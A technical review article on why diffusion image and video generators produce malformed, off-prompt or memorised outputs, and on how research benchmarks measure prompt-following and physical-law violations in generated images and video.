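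To see why, Lu and colleagues measured how far the score in one region $R$, such as the top left digit, depends on that same region. Their *local dependency ratio* compares squared gradients:

$$\text{LDR}(R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \partial s_R/\partial x_R\rVert^2}{\lVert \partial s_R/\partial x\rVert^2}\right].$$

A ratio of 1 means that nothing outside the region affects it. If all four quarters of a picture mattered equally, the ratio would be 0.25. In the U-Net, the ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. In the transformer, it started high and fell as accuracy rose.

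Both networks could have used the whole picture, so the bias comes from training. The researchers prove how it arises in a simple two-layer network when any two symbols are independent of each other. No single distant symbol then helps to predict a given one, so training from small initial weights first strengthens the connections from each symbol to itself. Once the network is in that state, the gradient no longer leads out of it. In balanced brackets, where every opening bracket needs a closing one, symbols in different positions are correlated. The U-Net learned to draw valid rows of brackets that were not in its training data, even though the rule looks harder.

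Independent choice of digits cannot explain all the results. Four digits chosen evenly and independently would obey the sum rule 6.7% of the time, well below the U-Net's 20.6%. They would also produce one of the held-back combinations about 2% of the time, well above the rate for either model. By the time of these measurements, both models had partly memorised the training combinations, so the paper's explanation fits the middle of training better than the end. Models trained on 1,000 common English words or 1,000 Chinese characters went through the same stages, producing blurred shapes first, then correct strokes or letters in meaningless arrangements, and finally copies of the training examples.

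Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, offer stronger evidence that locality matters. They worked out what a network would generate if the score at each pixel could depend only on a small neighbourhood and the same rule applied everywhere. The result is a mosaic of patches, each resembling some patch in the training data. After setting the neighbourhood size for each stage of denoising, they used their formula to predict the individual pictures that small trained networks generated from given noise. The predictions matched closely, with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes the agreement similarly.

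The formula also produces creatures with the wrong number of limbs. Late in denoising, the neighbourhoods are too small for one side of the body to affect the other, so a leg may appear wherever one could grow. Hands have the same problem, since each finger can be correct on its own while the number of fingers depends on the whole hand. The locality in these networks comes from their convolutional design, but Lu and colleagues found that training can produce it without one.

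### Do the two explanations conflict?

Strictly speaking, they describe different errors. Mode interpolation means that a sample lies on the straight line between two valid ones. If we write a left bracket as +1 and a right bracket as −1, every row of clear brackets is a corner of a cube with one dimension per bracket. No corner of a cube lies between two other corners, so a row of clear brackets that breaks the rule is a wrong combination of brackets rather than an interpolation in this sense. An interpolated row would show faded or blended brackets.

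Averaging and region-by-region sharpening could both contribute to the same error in a picture generator. In the example of the two squares, the averaged prediction under heavy noise can contain a faint square at the top and another at the bottom. If the network then sharpens each region separately, both squares can become solid. This sequence would explain why an in-between state can end in crisp detail, but no experiment described here tracks a faulty picture through these stages.

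The two groups get different results from the ideal score because they define it differently. Aithal and colleagues used the score of the distribution from which they had drawn their data, and sampling with it gave valid numbers. Kamb and Ganguli mean the score of the finite training set, which they show leads only to copies of the training images. A photograph generator has no access to the first score and could not make anything new with the second. The smoothing that fills the gaps between training images can produce a new valid hand or a hand with six fingers.

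### Detecting errors during sampling

Aithal and colleagues noticed that the clean image implied by each noise prediction, $\hat x_0$, usually settles down for valid samples but keeps changing for faulty ones. They measure the change as a variance over a chosen range of steps:

$$\text{Hal}(x)=\frac{1}{|T_2-T_1|}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2}\left(\hat x_0^{(t)}-\overline{\hat x_0}\right)^2.$$

A program can then discard samples with a high value. On Simple Shapes, this removed 95% of the faulty images and kept 95% of the good ones. On hands, where the researchers labelled about 130 images themselves, it removed 80% of the faulty images and kept 81% of the good ones.

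If 50 out of 1,000 Simple Shapes images are faulty, the filter misses two or three of them, but about half of the images it discards are good. Nearly a third of the labelled hands were faulty, and about one in ten would still be faulty after filtering. The best range of steps was the last 15 or 20 for the mixtures of bell curves, but an earlier stage for shapes, when the layout was still forming, so a user would have to find the right range for each new kind of picture. *When to Lock Attention* (2026), a paper on video diffusion, adopts the same measure.

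Filtering also helps when a model learns from generated images. Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the previous one. The share of faulty shapes grew rapidly, and after 20 generations the 25 modes of the grid had almost merged into one. Filtering by variance slowed this. Bhosale and colleagues could check generated pictures of playing cards more strictly, because a program could test each card against the rules. They kept adding only the valid cards to the original training set, and over six rounds the error rate fell from 7.98% to 1.07%. Training on generated data can therefore increase or reduce these errors, depending on how well an external check filters the data first.

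### Making the score sharper

If smoothing is the cause, a sharper score should help. In a method called *variance-guided score modulation*, Bhosale and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for scores that change too slowly from point to point. Calculating this change exactly for an image would take too much computation, so they estimate it from the variance that the network predicts for each pixel or latent value. The penalty is stronger towards the end of denoising, when Aithal and colleagues saw the largest effect.

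They report reductions in hallucinations of up to about 25%, apparently meaning percentage points. On Shapes, for example, the rate fell from 29.5% to 3.0%, a relative drop of about 90%.

| Data | Model | Standard training | With score modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Pixel diffusion | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Playing cards | Pixel diffusion | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Hands | Pixel diffusion | 23.3% | 5.2% |
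| Chess positions | Pixel diffusion | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| Hands | Latent diffusion, no prompt | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Hands | Latent diffusion, with prompt | 29.5% | 21.2% |
| Chess positions | Latent diffusion | 11.7% | 9.3% |

The gains are largest for pixel diffusion and much smaller for latent diffusion, which most large generators use. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because each image result comes from 600 generated pictures and the paper's figure for standard training on hands is 23.3% in one comparison and 11.0% in another.

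The chess results suggest that a sharper score does not simply produce more copies of the training data. A program can check whether a position breaks basic rules (by having two white kings or nine white pawns, for example) and whether it occurs in the training data. Out of 190,000 generated boards, the number that were valid and new rose from 60,842 with standard training to 77,421 with the full method. Over half of that gain came from training the network to predict variances, before the researchers added the new penalty.

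They also offer a mathematical argument. Let $x$ be a point at distance $\delta$ from the support, $C_b$ the lowest density that the model gives to any point of the support, $S$ the largest size of the learned score near it, and $L$ the greatest rate at which the score changes from place to place. A smoother score has a smaller $L$. Then

$$p_\theta(x)\;\ge\; C_b\,\exp\!\left(-S\delta-\tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right).$$

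The proof follows a straight line from the nearest point of the support to $x$. The score limits how fast the log density can fall along this line, so the density at $x$ must be greater than zero.

The role of $L$ in this argument is doubtful. If the score is never larger than $S$ along the line, the log density can fall by at most $S\delta$, which gives the stronger bound $C_b\,e^{-S\delta}$ without $L$. The bound is also only a lower limit, so a sharper score lowers the guaranteed minimum density outside the support but doesn't necessarily lower the actual density.

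The size of the score does matter, as the three bell curves show. Suppose we count 1.3, six standard deviations from the first mean, as the edge of the support. If the learned score never exceeded 20 in size between there and 1.5, the density at 1.5 would be at least 1.8% of the density at the edge. The true score reaches almost 200, and the true density falls by a factor of nearly $10^{14}$. A network whose score stays too small must therefore leave some probability between the modes. The evidence for score modulation itself comes from the experiments. On playing cards it greatly reduced wrong combinations, such as a number of symbols that did not match the card's value, although its estimate treats each pixel separately. Neither explanation obviously predicts this result.

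### Counting fingers

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how the sampler affects counting errors, such as a hand with the wrong number of fingers. They trained models on three data sets: simple shapes, computer-rendered mugs, apples and clocks on a table, and 5,050 photographs of hands. No training picture of shapes or objects contained two of the same kind, and every hand had five fingers. Other networks counted the objects or fingers in the generated images. For hands, a separate classifier first removed images too blurred or deformed to count.

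| Sampler | Shapes, wrong count | Objects, wrong count | Hands, wrong count | Hands, too poor to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 25 steps | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| DDIM, 100 steps | 2.3% | 8.9% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| DDPM, 1,000 steps | 0.6% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 2.4% |

DDPM did best throughout, as Ashiq and colleagues' analysis would predict, although it took at least ten times as many steps. With more DDIM steps, fewer hands were too unclear for their fingers to be counted, but more had the wrong number of fingers. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies. A simpler explanation is that more hands became clear enough to count. Among all countable hands, the share with the wrong number of fingers hardly changed, from 15.8% at 25 steps to 16.3% at 100.

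This also makes standard quality scores an unreliable guide to wrong finger counts. The most common, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares overall statistics of generated and real images. It closely tracked the share of blurred and deformed hands, but not the number of wrong counts. When the researchers trained a model to generate each hand together with an outline of its shape, wrong counts fell from 16.0% to 9.7% in the best case, while the quality score got worse. The outline probably helps because it makes the whole hand's structure easier to learn.

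Error rates depend heavily on the experiment. Three pixel-diffusion models trained on triangles, squares and pentagons produced errors in 0.6%, about 5% and 29.5% of their images. Bhosale and colleagues counted missing, misplaced and duplicated shapes as errors, and each model's data set arranged the shapes differently. Training the third model on only a quarter of its images raised its error rate to 89.7%. These figures don't measure how often a commercial generator draws a bad hand.

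### Large generators

Unlike these small models, large generators work on latents, follow prompts and use attention across the whole picture. They also learn from far more images. Attention in particular weakens the local account. Kamb and Ganguli's formula was less accurate at predicting the output of small networks with attention, with a median $r^2$ of 0.77 on a set of tiny photographs. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps turn the mosaic of patches into coherent objects.

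The closest evidence comes from two open models released in 2024. Fu and colleagues generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found that its errors changed with the sampler and the number of steps much as their own model's errors did. Lu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 the prompt "A blackboard with formulas", and both models produced nonsense on the blackboard. The estimated local dependency ratio in FLUX.1 was 0.93 at the beginning of denoising and about 0.80 later. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 it fell from 0.97 to 0.45, a drop that Lu and colleagues could not explain.

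A high ratio does not show that locality caused the nonsense. Sharpening the edge of a letter requires mostly nearby pixels even when the word is correct, and the researchers give only averages for the whole prompt. A better test would compare the ratio in correctly and incorrectly spelled words from the same model, or in five-fingered and six-fingered hands.

The prompt also affects how much a generator has to work out for itself. The bracket and digit models had to discover a rule from pictures alone. A generator asked for a blackboard has to invent the formulas on it, but one asked for a particular sentence gets the words through its text encoder and only has to draw them in order. Even so, when Lu and colleagues asked for a paper with a line from *Hamlet*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced spellings such as "nott" and "quesstion", though FLUX.1 made fewer such mistakes. Generators with stronger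 text encoders may well make fewer still, even if they have learned no more about spelling from pictures.

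## Why does a generated image depart from its prompt or source, or copy a training image?

A viewer can spot a sixth finger without knowing the prompt, but can detect other errors only by comparing the picture with its prompt, with the scene that a camera or scanner recorded, or with the training images. A picture can depart from its prompt by *omission*, when a requested object, colour or relation is missing or wrong, or by *addition*, when it contains something the prompt did not call for. A near-copy of a training image may match its prompt and look realistic.

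### How a request gets lost

For the prompt "a red book and a blue mug", a generator has to attach each colour to the right object, which researchers call *attribute binding*. In cross-attention, each position in the picture receives a weighted average of the vectors for the prompt's words. If the match scores at a position inside the mug are 2 for "mug" and 1 for each colour, a softmax over these three words gives "mug" a weight of 0.58 and each colour 0.21, which doesn't favour blue over red. The text encoder has to prevent this by recording in the vector for "blue" that it describes the mug. If that raises the score for "blue" to 2 and lowers the score for "red" to 0, the weights become 0.47 for "mug", 0.47 for "blue" and 0.06 for "red".

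Spatial relations are harder to pass on in this way, because "left of" describes a pair of objects, not a single position. Denoising starts from pure noise, so the network has to allocate space to the mug and the book before either exists. Counting has a similar problem. With "five mugs", every position receives the same word "five", the weights add up to one however many mugs are forming, and nothing in the operation counts them. As with fingers, each mug can be correct on its own while the total is wrong.

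When a prompt contains a negation, such as "a mug with no handle", the vector for "handle" makes a handle more likely unless the encoder has changed that vector to reflect the "no". Captions contain few negations to learn from, because people seldom write down what a photograph does not show. According to the survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), early researchers blamed both sparse data and model design, and a later collection of 228,000 image-caption pairs with negations has helped.

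Some indirect evidence suggests that text conditioning matters. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) compares versions of the generator Qwen-Image that differ in their text conditioning. On prompts with several relations, the score rose from 80.0 to 87.7 under the same automatic judge. The improvement does not show where the original system lost the relations.

### How well do generators follow prompts?

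*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) contains 800 prompts built from templates. Each prompt has three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). For example, "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. People checked each atom in the pictures generated for half of the prompts. A prompt counted as correct only if all its atoms were correct.

| Model, with rewritten prompts | Atoms correct | Whole prompts correct |
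|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.7% | 19.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 80.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 85.3% | 35.8% |

Much of the gap between the two columns arises because a prompt counts as right only if all its atoms are right. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the prompts would be fully right, close to Qwen-Image's 35.8%. The models drew objects well and did worst on counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing". Qwen-Image got 99% of objects right but only 60% of relative positions. Many of the wrong attributes belonged to another object in the prompt.

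*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer models than these on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. One prompt asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. An automatic judge first checks easy questions, such as whether the picture contains dice at all, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. For most hard questions, the judge draws boxes or lines on the picture, and a program then counts or measures them. The judge's verdicts agreed with those of human annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions. The strict score is the percentage of scored tasks that meet every requirement.

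| Strict score | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Instructions against common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Results the model must work out | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| All nine categories | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

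The rewritten prompts help to separate errors in working out what to draw from errors in drawing it. When a language model works out the numbers on the dice in advance, the image generator only has to draw them, and the score for such tasks rises from 6.5 to 55.8. Rewriting did not help with spatial tasks, which suggests that the difficulty there is in the drawing. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that drew the picture instead of generating pixels by sampling, and a program can repeat an instruction exactly 23 times. Its pictures got lower marks for appearance than those of GPT-Image-2.5.

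Low scores on such hard prompts are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary requests. We also can't attribute the scores to diffusion, because the companies behind these products keep the models closed. The researchers left out any task for which the judge could not place its boxes reliably. This happened more often with weaker models, so their scores may be too high.

An automatic judge can also become outdated. The original GenEval (2023) checks pictures with an object detector and CLIP. On its original prompts, it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave the same pictures 93.1%. In *EPIC* (2026), an audit by GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that the old checker had rejected. Newer judges also have problems. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) scored six generators separately on colour, shape, texture, position and number. On simple template prompts,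 all six did worst at shape, but on harder prompts written by people, five did worst at position. The scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings ($r = 0.222$, where 1 would be perfect), so neither the ranking of error types nor any single score is very reliable.

### Additions that nobody requested

These benchmarks mostly check whether the requested elements are present. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose to reserve the word "hallucination" for what a generator adds because of its biases. They call a missing or wrong element an alignment error instead. In their terms, alignment sets a lower bound on what the picture must contain, and hallucination concerns an upper bound on what it may contain. They distinguish three types:

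- **Object hallucination:** oranges appear in "a bowl of apples", or "a horse" always comes with a rider. If the prompt names the set of objects $O$, the hallucination is any non-empty set $O'$ in the picture with $O' \cap O = \emptyset$.
- **Attribute hallucination:** "a doctor" is consistently a man in a white coat, though the prompt mentions neither sex nor clothing.
- **Relation hallucination:** "a man and a dog" always shows the man walking the dog on a leash.

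Other researchers define hallucination differently. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) applies the word to requested content that comes out wrong, such as pears in place of peaches. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (2024) counts both objects the prompt didn't mention and requested objects that are missing. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the evaluator says which errors it includes.

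Kasaei and Rohban identify a gap in the benchmarks, but their formal definitions are too broad. A colour picture of a mug has to show the mug's colour even if the prompt doesn't give one. Taken literally, the attribute definition would make nearly every picture a hallucination, and the object definition would also count the table under the mug as one. Their examples use the words "consistently" and "always", which describe patterns across many pictures and suggest a better test. A set of pictures can be skewed even if no single picture is wrong, so an evaluator could generate 100 pictures of "a doctor" and compare the share of men with a stated reference, such as the share among real doctors or an even split.

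Prompt rewriting may reduce omissions while increasing additions, and a test that doesn't penalize additions would measure only the improvement. In Kamath and colleagues' test, rewriting raised the share of prompts that FLUX.1-dev rendered correctly from 15.3% to 29.5%. The rewriter added detail to the prompts, but the judges compared each image only with the original short prompt and did not penalize additions.

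### What guidance costs

Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, has a similar effect. If we treat the two predictions as scores, the guided score belongs to a distribution proportional to

$$p(x\mid c)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w} \;\propto\; p(x\mid c)\;p(c\mid x)^{w}.$$

The extra factor $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that a picture $x$ has the caption $c$. Guidance therefore favours pictures that most clearly suggest the prompt, even if many other pictures also match it.

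Suppose that 70% of the training pictures captioned "a doctor" show a white coat and 30% do not, and that this caption appears on half of all pictures of people in white coats but only one in 50 pictures of people without one. With $w = 2$, the weights become $0.7 \times 0.5^2 = 0.175$ and $0.3 \times 0.02^2 = 0.00012$, so fewer than one guided picture in a thousand would show a doctor without a white coat. (Real samplers follow this distribution only approximately, because they apply guidance separately at each noise level.) This invented example shows how guidance can turn a common association into an almost fixed attribute. The pictures are clearly of doctors, but they lose much of the variety among real doctors.

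Strong guidance can also make pictures look unnatural. In the earlier example with data at +1 and −1, it pushed the estimate past any value in the data. A similar overshoot in a picture can appear as excessive contrast or colour. People use moderate guidance because the results often look better than with none. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, note that it improves perceived quality while lowering the likelihood, a measure of how well a model covers real data.

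### Copies of training images

Memorisation is the opposite of an off-support error. A memorised picture looks realistic because it nearly copies a real training image. It may satisfy the prompt perfectly, but it can cause harm by exposing a private photograph or reproducing a protected work.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) searched for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million images. The researchers chose the 350,000 most-duplicated images, since earlier work had found duplicates far more likely to be memorised, and generated 500 pictures from each caption. Different random starts normally give different pictures, so they flagged a probable copy if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They extracted near-identical copies of over a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen.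 One was a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, which Stable Diffusion produced from her name alone. Copies were rare even among the likeliest cases, but the test was strict. A recognisable picture of Barack Obama did not count, because it was not close enough to any one training image.

The same study also tested models that take no prompt. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), the researchers trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. About a million samples from these models included copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.6% of the 50,000 in the set. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten images that a later model, version 6 of the commercial generator Midjourney, appears to have memorised.

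*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) later examined when copying begins, using networks trained on between 128 and 32,768 small grey portraits. In the main experiments, picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of portraits. Copying began after about 300 steps per portrait, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits. Doubling the width of the network roughly halved both times. Between these two points the model makes good new faces, and this period grows with the size of the training set. The same smoothness that leaves some samples between modes also delays copying. The network first learns a smooth function close to the true score, and only much later fits the jagged score of the particular training images.

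Bonnaire and colleagues stress that repeated passes through the data do not explain the delay in copying. This does not conflict with the finding about duplicates within a data set. Marion and Wu saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where more training images delayed copying and larger models began copying sooner, although the larger models' best pictures before that point were also better. Fréchet Inception Distance, the usual quality score, did not distinguish the new pictures from the copies.

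Marion and Wu conclude that we largely know why large generators do not memorise: their developers stop training long before copying would begin. That seems right for a typical image. But an image with a hundred near-duplicates has about a hundred times the influence on training, and the portrait of Lotz was copied even though the data set contained 160 million images.

### Restored images as evidence

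Some users need a picture of one particular thing, such as a suspect's face or a patient's knee. Rathkopf (2025) points out in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* that whether an inaccurate picture counts as an error depends on how people use it. A generated cat that doesn't resemble any living cat is misleading only if someone takes it for a photograph of a real one. Similarly, a sharpened face may be harmless in a family album but dangerous in court.

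Enlargement and medical reconstruction both try to recover a full image $x$ from an incomplete measurement $y = Ax$, where $A$ describes what the camera or scanner records. If some pattern $n$ leaves no trace in the measurement, so that $An = 0$, then

$$A(x+n) = Ax = y.$$

When a source image is too coarse to show whether a fine detail is present, a generator fills it in according to its training data. In Baker and Kanade's largest enlargements of faces, 64 pixels replace each original one. If the original pixel is the average of those 64, it supplies one of the 64 numbers needed to determine them, and statistics learned from other people's faces supply the other 63. A program can shrink the result and compare it with the original, which would catch a contradiction between them but not an invented scar too fine for the camera to record.

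Rathkopf mentions medical cases where generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, drew a fracture-like line in an unbroken bone or a lesion in healthy tissue. He does not say how often these errors occur.

### Can a scientific workflow contain the risk?

Rathkopf accepts that generative models will always make some errors, because no training set covers more than a tiny part of the possible outputs, but he denies that this makes the models unreliable for science. He calls the dangerous errors *corrosive hallucinations*. They change a researcher's conclusions, they do not come from a deliberate simplification, and nobody knows what conditions make them more likely. A workflow can therefore remove the danger without removing every error if it shows where errors tend to occur.

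His main example is AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules and sometimes generates structure where there is none. Its training penalises physically impossible results, such as atoms too close together. It also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, so that biologists know which parts to doubt. His other example, the weather model GenCast, was trained on records that already obey physical laws. It produces many forecasts from different random starts, and a wide spread among them signals uncertainty. On average, the spread closely matched the size of the actual errors.

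The philosopher Eamon Duede would object that such models only suggest hypotheses, and that experiments justify them. Rathkopf replies that people reasonably act on forecasts before they can check them, as skiers do when they plan a trip using GenCast. That reply is convincing, but it depends on good warning signals, and his account of them has weak points. In his main text, he says that AlphaFold's confidence score measures agreement between several predictions. In a footnote, he instead describes a part of the network that learned to estimate its error from experimentally confirmed structures. That estimate can also be wrong for an unfamiliar molecule. He also claims that GenCast's training penalises violations of physics, but the paper he cites for this is from 2021, three years before GenCast appeared.

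He also argues that Aithal and colleagues' definition would count genuine discoveries as hallucinations, since these too lie outside the training data. But he takes the density in their definition to be the model's estimate, whereas they mean the density of the real data. A new, correct protein structure belongs to the real distribution even if no training example resembles it. His objection does apply to their filter, which discards samples whose predictions keep changing and could discard an unusual but correct result.

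The most serious limit of comparing samples is that it misses errors every sample shares. The additions that Kasaei and Rohban describe are stable, so they don't show up as disagreement. If a generator puts a rider on every horse, a hundred samples will all show a rider. Likewise, a reconstruction model trained mostly on healthy knees might remove a rare lesion every time, with little apparent uncertainty. Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and can correct a shared error once they notice it. A radiologist who sees only the reconstructed scan has no such check unless someone takes a fuller scan or examines the knee in another way.

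## Why do generated videos break physical laws?

Each frame of a generated video can look like a photograph even when the sequence shows something impossible, as when the handle of the blue mug passed through someone's fingers. To find such errors, a viewer has to compare frames and check them against how the physical world behaves, rather than against a prompt or source image. Several groups published tests for these errors in 2026. All found that generators often break physical laws, but they disagree about which generators do so most.

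### What goes wrong

In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed catalogue of physical errors. They asked people with science or engineering degrees to mark and explain every error, or "glitch", in generated clips. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) describe further cases from simple mechanical scenes.

Objects in generated videos sometimes vanish, merge, duplicate or turn into other things. In one *Principia* clip that was supposed to show two balls falling, a third ball appeared. In another, two rolling cylinders deformed into different objects. A milder form of this error leaves the object in place, but its texture or fine shape changes abruptly from one frame to the next.

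Generated videos also get contact and causation wrong. In *Physion-Eval*, a drawer closes with nobody touching it, and things inside it move on their own. In a *Principia* clip, two balls roll down a ramp into wooden blocks, jump onto them and hardly push them. Effects can also come before their causes, as when one object breaks apart before the bullet reaches it.

Wrong acceleration can be obvious, as when a pendulum swings to its lowest point and hovers there. But a ball can also fall along a believable path at the wrong rate, an error that is hard to notice without measuring the motion.

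Other clips break conservation laws. A block of ice sprays water for no visible reason and grows while it melts. A hydraulic press crushes a little cucumber into far more pulp than its volume allows. Materials can also behave wrongly. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows a paper towel that dissolves in a liquid instead of soaking it up.

Drift appears only in longer videos. A program that extends a clip from its own earlier frames can slightly change a face, a colour or the water level in a glass with each new piece, even if no single piece contains an obvious glitch.

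### How often do experts find a glitch?

Zhang and colleagues built *Physion-Eval* from 2,486 real clips. Of these, 1,734 were third-person views of a physical process such as melting or a collision, and 752 were first-person views of people working in kitchens. Five generators received the first frame and a caption of each clip and produced their own versions. Two experts marked each generated clip independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

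The experts found at least one glitch in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person ones. For third-person clips, the rate ranged from 73.8% for Kling 2.5 to 93.1% for Hailuo 2.3. The researchers suggest that first-person clips are harder to generate because generators have less first-person footage to learn from and the camera moves more.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose scenes in which the physics matters and is easy to see. The generators did well on burning flames and sunsets, where rough patterns of movement are enough, and badly on collisions, cutting and crushing. The count also includes flickering textures and shapes, which are among the most common glitches but don't necessarily break any law of mechanics. The paper doesn't report how often the experts would find a glitch in real footage.

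A separate study did include real footage. Sixteen untrained viewers watched a mixture of real clips and generated clips that the researchers had already found to contain clear glitches. The measure was

$$J = \pi_R - \pi_G,$$

where $\pi_R$ is the share of real clips that viewers called realistic and $\pi_G$ is the same share for generated clips. A viewer who cannot tell them apart scores zero. Depending on the generator, viewers scored 25 to 37 percentage points on third-person clips and 48 to 62 on first-person clips. Ordinary people therefore notice many of these glitches, but they also miss many, especially in third-person clips.

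### How can a test measure a law without a ruler?

Counting glitches does not show how far a motion departs from a law. Measuring the departure is difficult because a generated clip has no known scale. If a ball falls from rest for $n$ frames, the distance in pixels should be

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\,g\,k\,\frac{n^2}{f^2},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $k$ the number of pixels per metre and $f$ the number of frames per second of real time. The clip shows only $d$ and $n$. A slow fall could mean weak gravity, a large ball far away or slow motion.

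Thozhiyoor and colleagues avoid this problem by putting two objects in the same scene. Two balls dropped from different heights share $g$, $k$ and $f$, which cancel:

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} = \left(\frac{n_1}{n_2}\right)^2.$$

*Principia* uses relations of this kind for eight phenomena, including sliding, rolling, bouncing, pendulums and springs. For most of them, if $F_1$ and $F_2$ are two quantities that should be equal, the score is

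$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}.$$

Suppose one ball falls four times as far as another. It should take twice as many frames, but in the clip it takes 16 frames and the other ball takes 10. The squared ratio of the frame counts is then 2.56 instead of 4, and the score is $1 - 1.44/6.56 \approx 0.78$.

The researchers filmed real scenes, gave the first frame and a prompt to six generators and tracked the objects in the resulting clips. The average scores ranged from 0.148 to 0.419, although all six generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Real recordings scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on the eight phenomena, so measurement error cannot explain the low scores. However, a clip gets zero if its objects do not move in roughly the right direction, so the averages combine clips with wrong timing and clips in which, for example, the blocks never slide.

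*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends measurement to 40 tasks that also cover light, liquids, melting, magnetism and electric charge. A program might measure the angle of a reflected ray or the water level. Visual consistency makes up 15% of the total score and the physical measurements 85%, but the measurements count only if the clip scores at least 80 out of 100 for consistency. Simple animations that followed the laws exactly averaged 97.53 on the physical measurements.

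The best of eight generators, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100 overall. A clip can look consistent and still get the physics wrong. Every free-fall clip passed the consistency check, yet the average score was only 26.61. Consistency contributed 12 to 15 of those points, so the physical measurements averaged only about 14 to 17 out of 100. All eight generators scored above 93 on connected vessels. The correct result there is water at the same height in each vessel, which a single still frame can show.

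*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses specialised vision models to estimate quantities such as the position, size and speed of objects. Of its 46 scores, 25 concern physics. Each scene comes in two versions, one with only a text prompt and one that also has a first image. Six generators scored between 18.7 and 30.0 out of 100 on mechanics and conservation laws, while the best score for following the prompt and image was 96.8. The researchers set the thresholds that turn measurements into scores by hand, so a score of 30 does not mean that 30% of the clips obeyed the laws.

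*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) uses human ratings instead. It tested eight generators on 250 prompts and kept the ratings of 352 people after quality checks. They scored each clip from 1 to 5 on general questions and on whichever of 13 physical laws applied to it. No generator averaged more than 3.28 overall. Solid objects had the lowest average (2.79), followed by fluids (3.08) and light (3.24). Because the prompts state the outcome, for example that a ball reaches the edge of a table and falls off, *PhyGround* tests whether a generator can show a given event properly more than whether it can predict the event.

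| Test | What it measures | Generators | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physion-Eval* | Glitches found by experts | Sora 2, Veo 3.1 Fast, Kling 2.5, Hailuo 2.3, Wan 2.2 | Glitches in 83.3% of third-person and 93.5% of first-person clips |
| *PhyGround* | Human ratings for 13 laws | Veo 3.1, OmniWeaving, two sizes of Wan 2.2, two of Cosmos 2.5, two LTX models | Best overall rating 3.28 out of 5 |
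| *Principia* | Relations between two moving objects | Gemini Omni Flash, Veo 3.1, two sizes of Wan 2.2, two of Cosmos 2.5 | 0.148 to 0.419 out of 1 |
| *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* | Physical measurements in 40 tasks | Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3, Cosmos 3 Super, Wan 2.2, VBVR-Wan2.2, LingBot-Video, HunyuanVideo 1.5, CogVideoX1.5 | 18.81 to 57.76 out of 100 |
| *PVBench* | Mostly measured quantities, some scores from an AI judge | Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3, LingBot-Video, Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2, SANA-Video 2.0 | 18.7 to 30.0 out of 100 for mechanics and conservation laws |

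### Why do the scores disagree?

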